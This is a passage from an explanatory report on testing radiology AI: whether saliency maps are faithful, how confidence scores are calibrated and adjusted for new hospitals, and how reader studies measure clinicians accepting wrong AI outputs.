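The third test is whether a method gives a similar map when the developer trains the model again. Arun and colleagues trained two models of the same design on the same data and scored the similarity of their maps for the same X-rays from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). For pneumothorax, the most repeatable saliency method, XRAI, scored 0.643, and the least repeatable scored 0.176. Two models trained specifically to outline the pneumothorax scored 0.976.

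A low score isn't necessarily the fault of the saliency method. Two models can reach the same answer from different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. A high score can also mislead, because a method that depends little on the model's weights will give similar maps for two models. XRAI was the most repeatable method and the best at locating pneumothorax, yet it failed the randomization test in the same experiments.

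None of the eight methods passed every test that Arun and colleagues set. For a hospital, repeatability matters most when the manufacturer updates the software. An update may change the heatmaps without changing the accuracy figures, and radiologists who had learned how the old maps behaved would have to learn the new ones.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues later looked for cases where a model's answers change but its saliency map doesn't. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, they subtly altered chest X-rays and reduced a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. An unchanged saliency map therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is working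 as well as before, although ordinary X-rays may cause fewer problems than deliberately altered ones.

### Looking for shortcuts

The fourth test is whether a saliency map can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of disease, such as a chest drain in X-rays labelled pneumothorax. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that AI for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays had learned shortcuts, and Chapagai and colleagues cite this finding as one reason models often do worse at a new hospital.

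Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, put known artifacts into training images so they could be certain that some models relied on them. They then measured whether explanations revealed this reliance to a person who didn't know which artifact to look for. They tested three kinds of explanation, including methods that credit parts of the input, such as saliency maps. All were ineffective, especially for artifacts that a person can't readily see, such as a blurred background. The methods that credit parts of the input also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artifact when it didn't, an error that could lead a radiologist to reject a correct flag.

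*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations from models that rely on an artifact with explanations from models that don't. A developer can build both kinds of model to make this comparison, but a radiologist has only the finished product.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the person reading the map already knows. A radiologist who has heard that chest drains can mislead a model can check whether the heatmap covers one, and if the drain is far from any likely lung collapse, the map may be a useful warning. But drains usually lie close to the air they are meant to remove, and a coarse map can't separate the two.

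### Telling right flags from wrong ones

The fifth test is whether the map helps to distinguish right flags from wrong ones. This is the most important test for contesting an output. A method could do badly on the others and still be useful if its maps looked different when the model was wrong.

Chapagai and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They trained their convolutional network and vision transformer on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and two Hanoi hospitals counted as one site. Each model made up to 12 decisions per X-ray, one for each finding, for a total of 303,768. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

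They summarized each map by its "anatomical enrichment", which measures how strongly it concentrates on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the map's total that falls in the chest) / (share of the image that the chest occupies)

If 80% of the map's total saliency falls in the chest, and the chest takes up half the image, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If implausible maps were a sign of wrong flags, the maps for wrong flags would have lower enrichment than the maps for correct flags.

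For the convolutional network, typical enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Confidence" is how far the model's score was above the threshold.

| Site | Convolutional network: enrichment | Convolutional network: confidence | Transformer: enrichment | Transformer: confidence |
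| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Confidence was a better guide than enrichment in every case, though only a modest one. (Calibration is a separate matter.)

Enrichment could still have been useful if it had caught errors that confidence missed. Chapagai and colleagues therefore built an error detector from two measures of confidence, the score's distance from the threshold and how much the score changed when they flipped the image left to right. They set up the detector at the NIH with and without enrichment and tried both versions at all three sites. The results ruled out an improvement of more than 0.011 on the scale in the table, for either model at any site.

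In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector for the convolutional network worse. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the relation was reversed. LIME and SHAP maps moved in the same direction between the two sites, so the reversal wasn't specific to Grad-CAM.

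Much of the difference between the sites probably came from which findings the model flagged at each one and how often each finding was wrong. The NIH labels also came from an automated reading of radiology reports, while five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels. Setting up the detector again with Hanoi's own labels corrected the direction but still didn't make enrichment useful for flags. Whatever the cause, a hospital can't assume that a rule for reading heatmaps will work in its own department because it worked where the manufacturer developed the software.

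A hospital that kept only half of the convolutional network's flags would have fewer wrong ones if it chose them by confidence rather than by enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of all the network's flags were wrong, compared with 42.1% of the most confident half and 50.3% of the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, 64.8% of the half with the highest enrichment were wrong, slightly more than the 63.6% of all flags. Keeping the more confident half reduced the share of wrong flags by 6 to 14 percentage points for both models at every site.

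When the detector was set up again on local labels, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 for both models at Stanford and for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital with labeled cases would do better to use them to adjust its thresholds, and their results support that. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% with the NIH threshold, although the network still ranked patients with edema fairly well.

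The study has important limits. It used research models, not commercial products, and only 16 X-rays with a pneumothorax from Stanford and 18 from Hanoi. Enrichment is also a crude summary because it counts the entire chest as the right place, so a map over the healthy lung scores as well as one over the collapsed lung. A radiologist who compares the map closely with the image might notice errors that enrichment doesn't measure. Chapagai and colleagues didn't run a reader study, so their results can't show whether radiologists would notice these errors.

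### What maps are useful for

Heatmaps can reveal gross failures. A radiologist doesn't need to understand neural networks to be suspicious when the brightest area is outside the body or over the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. Such maps may be uncommon with a decent convolutional network. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, fewer than 3% of the network's flags had a map less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. Because maps can wrongly suggest that the network relied on an artifact, a strange one is a reason to re-examine the X-ray before deciding whether to reject the flag.

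A map can also help a clinician find a lesion she has overlooked. It doesn't have to be faithful for this, because she can check the highlighted area herself. At Stanford, when the convolutional network correctly flagged a finding, the map's brightest point was inside it 68.7% of the time, which could make the map a useful hint.

The best evidence that saliency maps are useful comes from model developers. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a model to distinguish photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, but it was right only 82% of the time on a more balanced set of test images. Grad-CAM maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. Unlike a radiologist reviewing a single flag,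 they could compare many images and test their suspicion by retraining the model.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They showed 54 online workers maps from two models that had both answered correctly, and asked which model seemed more reliable. The workers tended to choose the model that was more accurate overall, most clearly with Guided Grad-CAM. Two years later, that method failed Adebayo's randomization test. People may get something useful from a map that doesn't depend much on the model's weights, but their confidence in the map is poor evidence that it is faithful.

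### What a manufacturer can claim

*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, which applies saliency maps to MRI scans, says that passing the randomization test is the minimum requirement for a method to measure the model. It also says that good results on this and similar checks aren't evidence that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures. A manufacturer that says its heatmap "shows why the AI flagged this image" is therefore claiming more than any of the five tests can support.

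| Test passed | What the manufacturer can claim | What remains unproven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomization | The map depends on what the model learned | That it highlights what determined the score |
| Location, compared with a moved or fixed area | The map helps locate a finding that is present | That the model relied on the finding, or that the map is useful when the flag is false |
| Repeatability | Retraining the model gives similar maps | That the maps are faithful |
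| Shortcuts | The map reveals the particular artifacts tested, at the measured rate | That it would reveal an artifact nobody thought to test |
| Right and wrong flags | The map improves on confidence alone at the hospitals tested | That it would do so at another hospital, or that clinicians would catch more errors |

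## Testing a confidence score

In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence scores separated right flags from wrong ones better than saliency maps did. To do this, the scores only have to rank the flags in roughly the right order. A radiologist who sees 0.80 beside a flag will probably read it as an 80% chance of a collapsed lung, but that reading is correct only if the scores are calibrated. Manufacturers and hospitals can measure calibration, and it often changes when the software moves to a new hospital.

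### Where the number comes from

A neural network that looks for one condition ends by producing a raw number called a logit, which can be any size, positive or negative. The software converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with a fixed formula, the sigmoid function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives 0.50, a logit of 1.39 gives 0.80 and a logit of 3 gives 0.95. The result always looks like a probability, even if the network is useless. A network with random weights would display 0.80 if its logit were 1.39.

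Training pushes scores toward real probabilities, because developers usually penalize the network more when it gives the correct answer a lower score. With unlimited data, only the true probabilities would minimize this penalty. With limited data, the network eventually gets almost every training image right, and it can then reduce the penalty further by making its scores more extreme. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues suggested this explanation for the overconfidence they found in image classifiers. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. In one of their networks, the error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of its probabilities got worse.

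### Checking calibration on ten cases

Suppose a hospital checks ten X-rays against the patients' final diagnoses. The software gave five of the X-rays a score of 0.20 and the other five a score of 0.80.

| Score | X-rays | With pneumothorax | Observed share | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share for each group against the group's average score:

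observed share = cases with the condition / cases in the group

Perfectly calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Here the low group is on the line and the high group is below it, so the software is overconfident when it flags an X-ray. Real scores vary, so the hospital sorts them into ranges, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and plots one point per range.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

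ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / all cases) × |observed share − average score|

In the example, it is (5/10 × 0) + (5/10 × 0.20) = 0.10.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

A score of 0.80 has a squared error of 0.04 if the lung has collapsed and 0.64 if it hasn't. The squared errors for the ten cases add up to 2.20, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.22. Lower is better for both measures.

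Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be useless. If the software had given all ten X-rays a score of 0.40, its ECE would be zero, because four of the ten patients have a pneumothorax. But the radiologist couldn't use the scores to work out which four. The Brier score would be 0.24, worse than before, because it also depends on how well the scores separate patients who have a pneumothorax from those who don't.

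Ten cases are far too few for a real test. If one more of the high-scoring patients had had a pneumothorax, the ECE would have been zero instead of 0.10. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE depends on how researchers group the scores and is sensitive to small test sets.

The Brier score and ECE can also rank models differently. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, found that Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056) but Gemini had the much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251). A buyer should ask for both, along with a reliability diagram that gives the number of cases in each group. Separate results for flagged cases are also worth requesting, because where 95% of patients don't have the condition, thousands of easy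 low scores can hide poor calibration among the flags.

### Temperature scaling

Developers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the network. The most common method is probably temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit / T))

The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of cases kept out of training. T is typically above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024). A T above 1 pulls scores toward 0.50. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.67. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% on photographs in 100 everyday categories.

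Temperature scaling doesn't change how the model ranks X-rays. Dividing two logits by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger, and the sigmoid function gives the larger logit the higher score. The AUROC therefore stays the same. A score of 0.50 also stays at 0.50, so software with that threshold flags the same X-rays. Recalibrating a product this way makes its scores more accurate as probabilities, but it doesn't make the model any better at detecting a collapsed lung.

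Temperature scaling keeps patients in the same order when the score covers one condition. If a model divides 100% among several diagnoses, however, scaling can occasionally change how patients rank by confidence in their leading diagnosis. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes. The top two answers for image A have 45% and 40%. The top answer for image B has 40%, and the other three have 20% each. At a temperature of 0.3, the top answer rises to 59% for image A and 77% for image B, so image B now ranks higher.

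### The same score at another hospital

Suppose the pneumothorax software is well calibrated at a hospital where 20% of the patients have the condition, so a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of pneumothorax. The same software is then installed at a second hospital, where only 5% of the patients have it. Collapsed lungs look the same at both hospitals, and so do lungs that haven't collapsed.

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a patient has the condition divided by the probability that she doesn't:

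1. At the first hospital, the odds before anyone looks at the X-ray are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
2. A score of 0.80 means odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4, so the image has multiplied the odds by 16.
3. At the second hospital, the starting odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.
4. The same image multiplies them by 16, which gives 0.84. As a probability, that is 0.84/1.84, or about 0.46.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general formula for any number of classes. For two classes it amounts to:

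new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

The software at the second hospital still displays 0.80 and flags the X-ray, although the patient is slightly more likely not to have a collapsed lung than to have one. The chance of a collapsed lung there is 50% at a score of about 0.83 and 17% at the flagging threshold of 0.50.

The corrected probability of 0.46 is below the threshold, so software that applied the correction would drop the flag. That could be a serious mistake, because missing a collapsed lung is much worse than a false alarm. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In that case, the hospital should both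 correct the score and lower the threshold.

Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.50 unchanged. Godau and colleagues therefore also add a fixed amount to the logits. In the pneumothorax case, adding −1.56 takes the logit from 1.39 to −0.17 and the score from 0.80 to 0.46. They tested the approach on 30 medical image tasks by changing the mix of patients in the test data. Calibration without the correction generally got worse as the mix moved further from the one used in development, but the correction kept the error close to zero and reduced the expected cost of the models' decisions by an average of 25%. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

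These results somewhat overstate how well the correction works, because the researchers changed only how common each condition was. The correction fails if the images differ too. For example, an untreated patient's X-ray won't contain the chest drain that the model may have relied on at the first hospital. A different scanner, more small pneumothoraces or more elderly patients with skin folds could also change the factor of 16.

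The prevalence correction also fails if the original score was badly calibrated or the hospital uses the wrong prevalence. A hospital average of 5% may combine 15% in intensive care with 1% among outpatients, and neither group's scores should be corrected using the average. Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate prevalence from the model's own scores on new patients, but in a simulation where the true prevalence was 10%, their method gave 14.7% on average. Godau and colleagues say that a hospital still needs to validate the result on its own data.

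### Ambiguous images and unfamiliar patients

A score near 0.50 usually means the image is ambiguous. For example, a faint line at the edge of the lung could be a small pneumothorax or a skin fold, and the training data contained similar lines of both kinds. More training data won't settle the question for this patient, but another X-ray or a CT scan might.

A model can also be unreliable because the patient is unlike anyone in its training data. Suppose the training data included no X-rays of patients with very large bullae, air-filled spaces that can form in lungs damaged by emphysema. A bulla can look a lot like a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) because both can appear as a dark area with few lung markings. The features the network uses to detect a pneumothorax may respond strongly, producing a high logit and a score of 0.99.

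The model is wrong with high confidence because the logit measures only how strongly the image supports one answer over the other, not how similar the image is to the training images. The software must divide 100% between "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", with no third option for a patient it can't assess. More training data from such patients would help.

A radiologist should look for more evidence about the patient when the image is ambiguous, but should disregard the confidence score when the patient is unlike those the system was tested on. She can't distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty from the score alone. She is more likely to recognize the second from the manufacturer's description of its test patients.

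Developers can improve calibration on images from new settings. Roschewitz and colleagues did so by adding non-medical photographs of textures to the data they used for recalibration, but this often worsened calibration on images from the original setting. Averaging several separately trained models also helped, probably because such models tend to disagree about unfamiliar images.

### Prediction sets

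Conformal prediction replaces the score with a set of possible answers. To build the sets, a developer might take 99 X-rays with known diagnoses that the network didn't train on, and note the score the correct answer received on each. If the software gave pneumothorax 0.80 and the lung had not collapsed, the correct answer received 0.20. For a 90% guarantee, the developer finds the tenth-lowest of these 99 scores. If that score is 0.30, the software lists every answer that scores at least 0.30 for each new patient.

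An X-ray with a pneumothorax score of 0.80 gets the set {pneumothorax}, because "no pneumothorax" scores only 0.20. An X-ray with a score of 0.60 gets a set with both answers, so the radiologist knows that the software can't rule out either.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer for at least 90% of new patients, on average. This guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, provided the new patients come from the same population as the 99. It can therefore fail when the system is moved to another hospital.

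The 90% guarantee is an average across patients, not the chance that each patient's set is right. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 600 get both answers and 400 get one. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all 100 permitted errors fall among the other 400. When a radiologist sees a single answer, it is wrong 25% of the time.

The error rate can also be much higher among sick patients than healthy ones. If 50 of the 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, the software could include the correct answer for 890 of the 950 healthy patients and only 10 of the 50 sick ones, and still reach 90%. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate cutoff for each diagnosis, which gives a guarantee for patients with a pneumothorax as a group, but not for any individual patient.

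### Leaving doubtful cases to the clinician

Software can also withhold its least confident outputs and leave those cases to the clinician, which is called deferral. Coverage is the share of cases for which the software gives an output, and risk is the share of those outputs that are wrong.

Suppose a hospital ranks ten outputs from most to least confident, and the fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong.

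| Outputs kept | Coverage | Wrong | Risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Top seven | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| Top five | 50% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Top three | 30% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Withholding three outputs cuts the risk by more than half. Withholding two more raises it, because the software discards two correct outputs and keeps the confident error ranked fourth, which might be the output for the patient with the bulla.

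Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between a real ranking and a perfect one. Here that gap is 14 percentage points at 70% coverage. They show that recalibration does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order of the cases. A manufacturer that wants to offer deferral needs a better ranking, for example by combining several models. Even a better ranking can't remove errors on truly ambiguous images.

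Clinical evidence for selective use is still thin. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several ways of combining radiologists with AI. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking of patients, radiologists scored 83.0 alone, 84.0 with AI assistance and 84.3 when the AI's opinion counted only in uncertain cases, a gain of just 0.3 points from the restriction. Combining the radiologist's and the AI's judgments scored much higher, at 88.4. Using the AI only in uncertain cases is also not quite deferral, in which the AI would withdraw from those cases.

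Whether deferral helps also depends on the clinician who takes the withheld cases. These are often the hardest, so she may be less accurate on them than usual. Deferral needs particular care in triage software, because a radiologist could mistake a withheld output for a negative one.

### Measurements at new hospitals and across patient groups

Recent studies mostly find that when a model is moved to a new site, its ranking of patients holds up better than its scores and thresholds. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from the NIH to Stanford, its average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. But at the original threshold, its sensitivity for an enlarged heart dropped from 40.9% to 13.6%, and its sensitivity for edema also dropped. A hospital could therefore use such a model fairly safely to rank patients, but be badly misled if it relied on the model to flag them.

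Roschewitz and colleagues made the broadest comparison of calibration, covering 420 models and eight tasks, four of them medical (chest X-rays, mammograms, retinal photographs and microscope slides). Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated in new settings than models trained from scratch. Newer calibration methods designed for use in new settings were not necessarily better than simpler ones. On several tasks, including chest X-rays, the changes that improved calibration in the new setting made it worse in the original one, so a manufacturer may not be able to offer one configuration that is best for every customer.

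Local recalibration makes a model's confidence scores easier to interpret but does not improve detection. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* tested two chest X-ray models on data from outside their training hospitals, where their average AUROCs were only 0.733 and 0.714. Recalibrating the models on separate cases made their probabilities easier to interpret but did not change the AUROCs.

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that the system did best on obvious findings, such as pneumothorax and fractures, and worse on subtle ones. Its performance also varied between centers, which supports checking the default threshold locally.

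A low Brier score doesn't show on its own that a model is well calibrated, because the score also reflects how well the model ranks patients. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* tested software that uses chest CT scans to identify hearts that pump poorly, and described its calibration as stable because the Brier score at a second hospital was 0.117. About 17% of the scans there were abnormal, so giving every patient a score of 0.17 would have produced a Brier score of about 0.144. The software did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

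The same study compared sex, age and racial groups by AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. Suppose 100 men and 100 women each receive a score of 0.80, and 90 of the men and 70 of the women have the condition. The score matches the overall rate of 80%, but it is too low for men and too high for women. A buyer should ask for a reliability diagram for each major patient group, with enough cases in each group to make the diagram meaningful.

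### Confidence stated by language models

A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers when a user asks. This statement is generated text, not a score from a classifier's final step, and it may have little connection to how often the model is right.

Calibration is fairly good on exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the fifth-best calibration. Averaged across the models, ECE was 0.041 in the best specialty and 0.141 in the worst, so a single overall figure could mislead a hospital that uses a model in one specialty.

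A model can also be cautious overall but overconfident in the cases where a clinician needs help. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model answered most types of case perfectly while stating a confidence of 75% to 85%. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, but its average confidence was still 73%.

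Results on medical images are worse. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three low- and mid-priced models on 78 cases with patients' own photographs. On the strictest measure, the best model agreed with a pair of dermatologists about as often as a third dermatologist did (29.1% against 28.6%). But the models' confidence ratings were too high and almost unrelated to the difficulty of the case. Dolphin and Knowles consider the ratings unsafe for deciding which cases to pass to a clinician.

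In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, Gemini's average stated confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.400, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% confidence would have scored. ChatGPT did better, at 0.230, but its confidence also hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

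Newer models may give more reliable confidence scores. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test, the Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.103 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.213 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adapting a model for medicine does not guarantee reliable scores. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of diagnosis, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro best matched their confidence to the plausible diagnoses, while several models adapted for medicine or radiology did poorly.

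*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration on questions about medical images, at least for fairly small models. Asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often its answers agree worked better overall than asking it to state its confidence as a number, but it takes more computing.

### Percentages, categories and intervals

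Even a calibrated score can mislead a radiologist if the display leaves out what she needs to interpret it. The table shows four ways to present the score of 0.80 at the hospital where 5% of patients have a pneumothorax.

| Format | What the radiologist sees | What she could misunderstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | 80% | The figure comes from a hospital where the condition is four times as common |
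| Category | "High" | Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 may get the same word |
| Interval | 60% to 92% | The range may describe how much retrained models would differ, not the patient's full uncertainty |
| Local frequency | "Of 100 X-rays with this score here, about 46 show a pneumothorax" | The figure may not fit her patient's ward or age group |

The local frequency is probably the best choice, because it corrects for prevalence and gives the radiologist a clear reference group. But the hospital has to collect outcomes to calculate it, and a small hospital may have too few cases with similar scores.

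Experimental evidence is clearer for telling users about uncertainty than for any one format. Boie and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the model expressed uncertainty. The experiment doesn't establish whether clinicians understand a percentage better than a category or an interval. A buyer can cheaply test clinicians' understanding by showing them the actual display and asking how many of 100 patients with that result they would expect to have the condition.

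### Using a score to contest an output

A radiologist can use a well-calibrated score to decide which outputs to doubt. At the second hospital, the corrected figure of 46% is a good reason for her to examine the flagged X-ray again before accepting or rejecting the flag.

Knowing that the software is right less than half the time at this score doesn't give the clinician a reason to put to a colleague. The figure applies equally to the 46 patients in 100 who do have a collapsed lung, and it identifies nothing on this X-ray for the colleague to check. A skin fold that moves on a repeat X-ray would give her such a reason, whatever the score.

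## Testing whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

A saliency map that passes every technical test, or a well-calibrated confidence score, may still not help a radiologist reject a false positive. The way to test this is to show clinicians wrong outputs and count how many they accept. In such experiments, clinicians often accept wrong outputs, and the usual explanations do little to stop them. Explanations can sometimes help clinicians use correct outputs, though, which is largely why some studies report good results.

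### Designing the experiment

A good reader study of this question has five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers, for example X-rays of patients who also had a CT scan.
2. Give each case an output, and make some of the outputs wrong without telling the clinicians which.
3. Randomly assign each clinician to see the output alone, with a saliency map, with a confidence score, or with both.
4. Record the clinician's diagnosis before and after she sees the output.
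5. Count the wrong outputs she accepts and the right outputs she rejects.

Ideally, the wrong outputs used in the test should be mistakes the product has actually made. A researcher who invents a mistake must also invent its heatmap, which may make the mistake easier or harder for clinicians to catch than a real heatmap would.

Recording a clinician's diagnosis before they see the AI's output shows whether the output changed their mind. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 study of trainees reading breast images, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Some of those trainees might have made the same mistake unaided. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested AI agents and avoided this problem by counting only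 cases the agent had first answered correctly. Giving up a right answer because of a wrong automated cue is a commission error, while missing something because the software didn't flag it is an omission error.

The results should include two rates:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / wrong outputs shown

under-reliance = right outputs rejected / right outputs shown

Average accuracy can hide a change in either. In this invented example, the output is yes or no, so a clinician who rejects a wrong output gets the right diagnosis.

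| | Output alone | Output with map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Accuracy if 10% of outputs are wrong | 87% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy if 50% of outputs are wrong | 75% | 67.5% |

The saliency map makes clinicians more willing to accept every output, right or wrong. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, average accuracy rises, and a manufacturer could truthfully report that the map helps. If more than 20% are wrong, average accuracy falls. The researcher chooses the percentage of wrong outputs, so the average partly depends on the study's design.

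### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

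| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI was right, so an experiment without wrong suggestions would not have shown most of the value of experience.

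These figures don't show exactly how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that the researchers didn't compare the results with the radiologists' performance without AI. The radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers checked 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall), with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

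Experience protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, although 30 readings per group is a small sample. The difference may also be partly due to the task. The false marks included normal variations in the arteries, which an expert can recognize by looking at the marked spot, whereas a suggested BI-RADS rating gives her nothing so specific to check.

Diagnostic software can lead even skilled readers to miss more cancers. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis of older software for detecting breast cancer. The software raised sensitivity by 0.016 among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 0.145 among the six best readers. An average across all readers would have hidden both effects.

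Omission errors can be just as serious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, and they looked less often and for less time in these cases. The eye-tracking data are stronger evidence than the teleradiologists' own reports that they looked less carefully after a negative result.

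According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch has suggested remedies for automation bias that include showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system produces its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The first two resemble the confidence scores and explanations that vendors already offer.

### Adding a heatmap or a box

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at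 random, also saw heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

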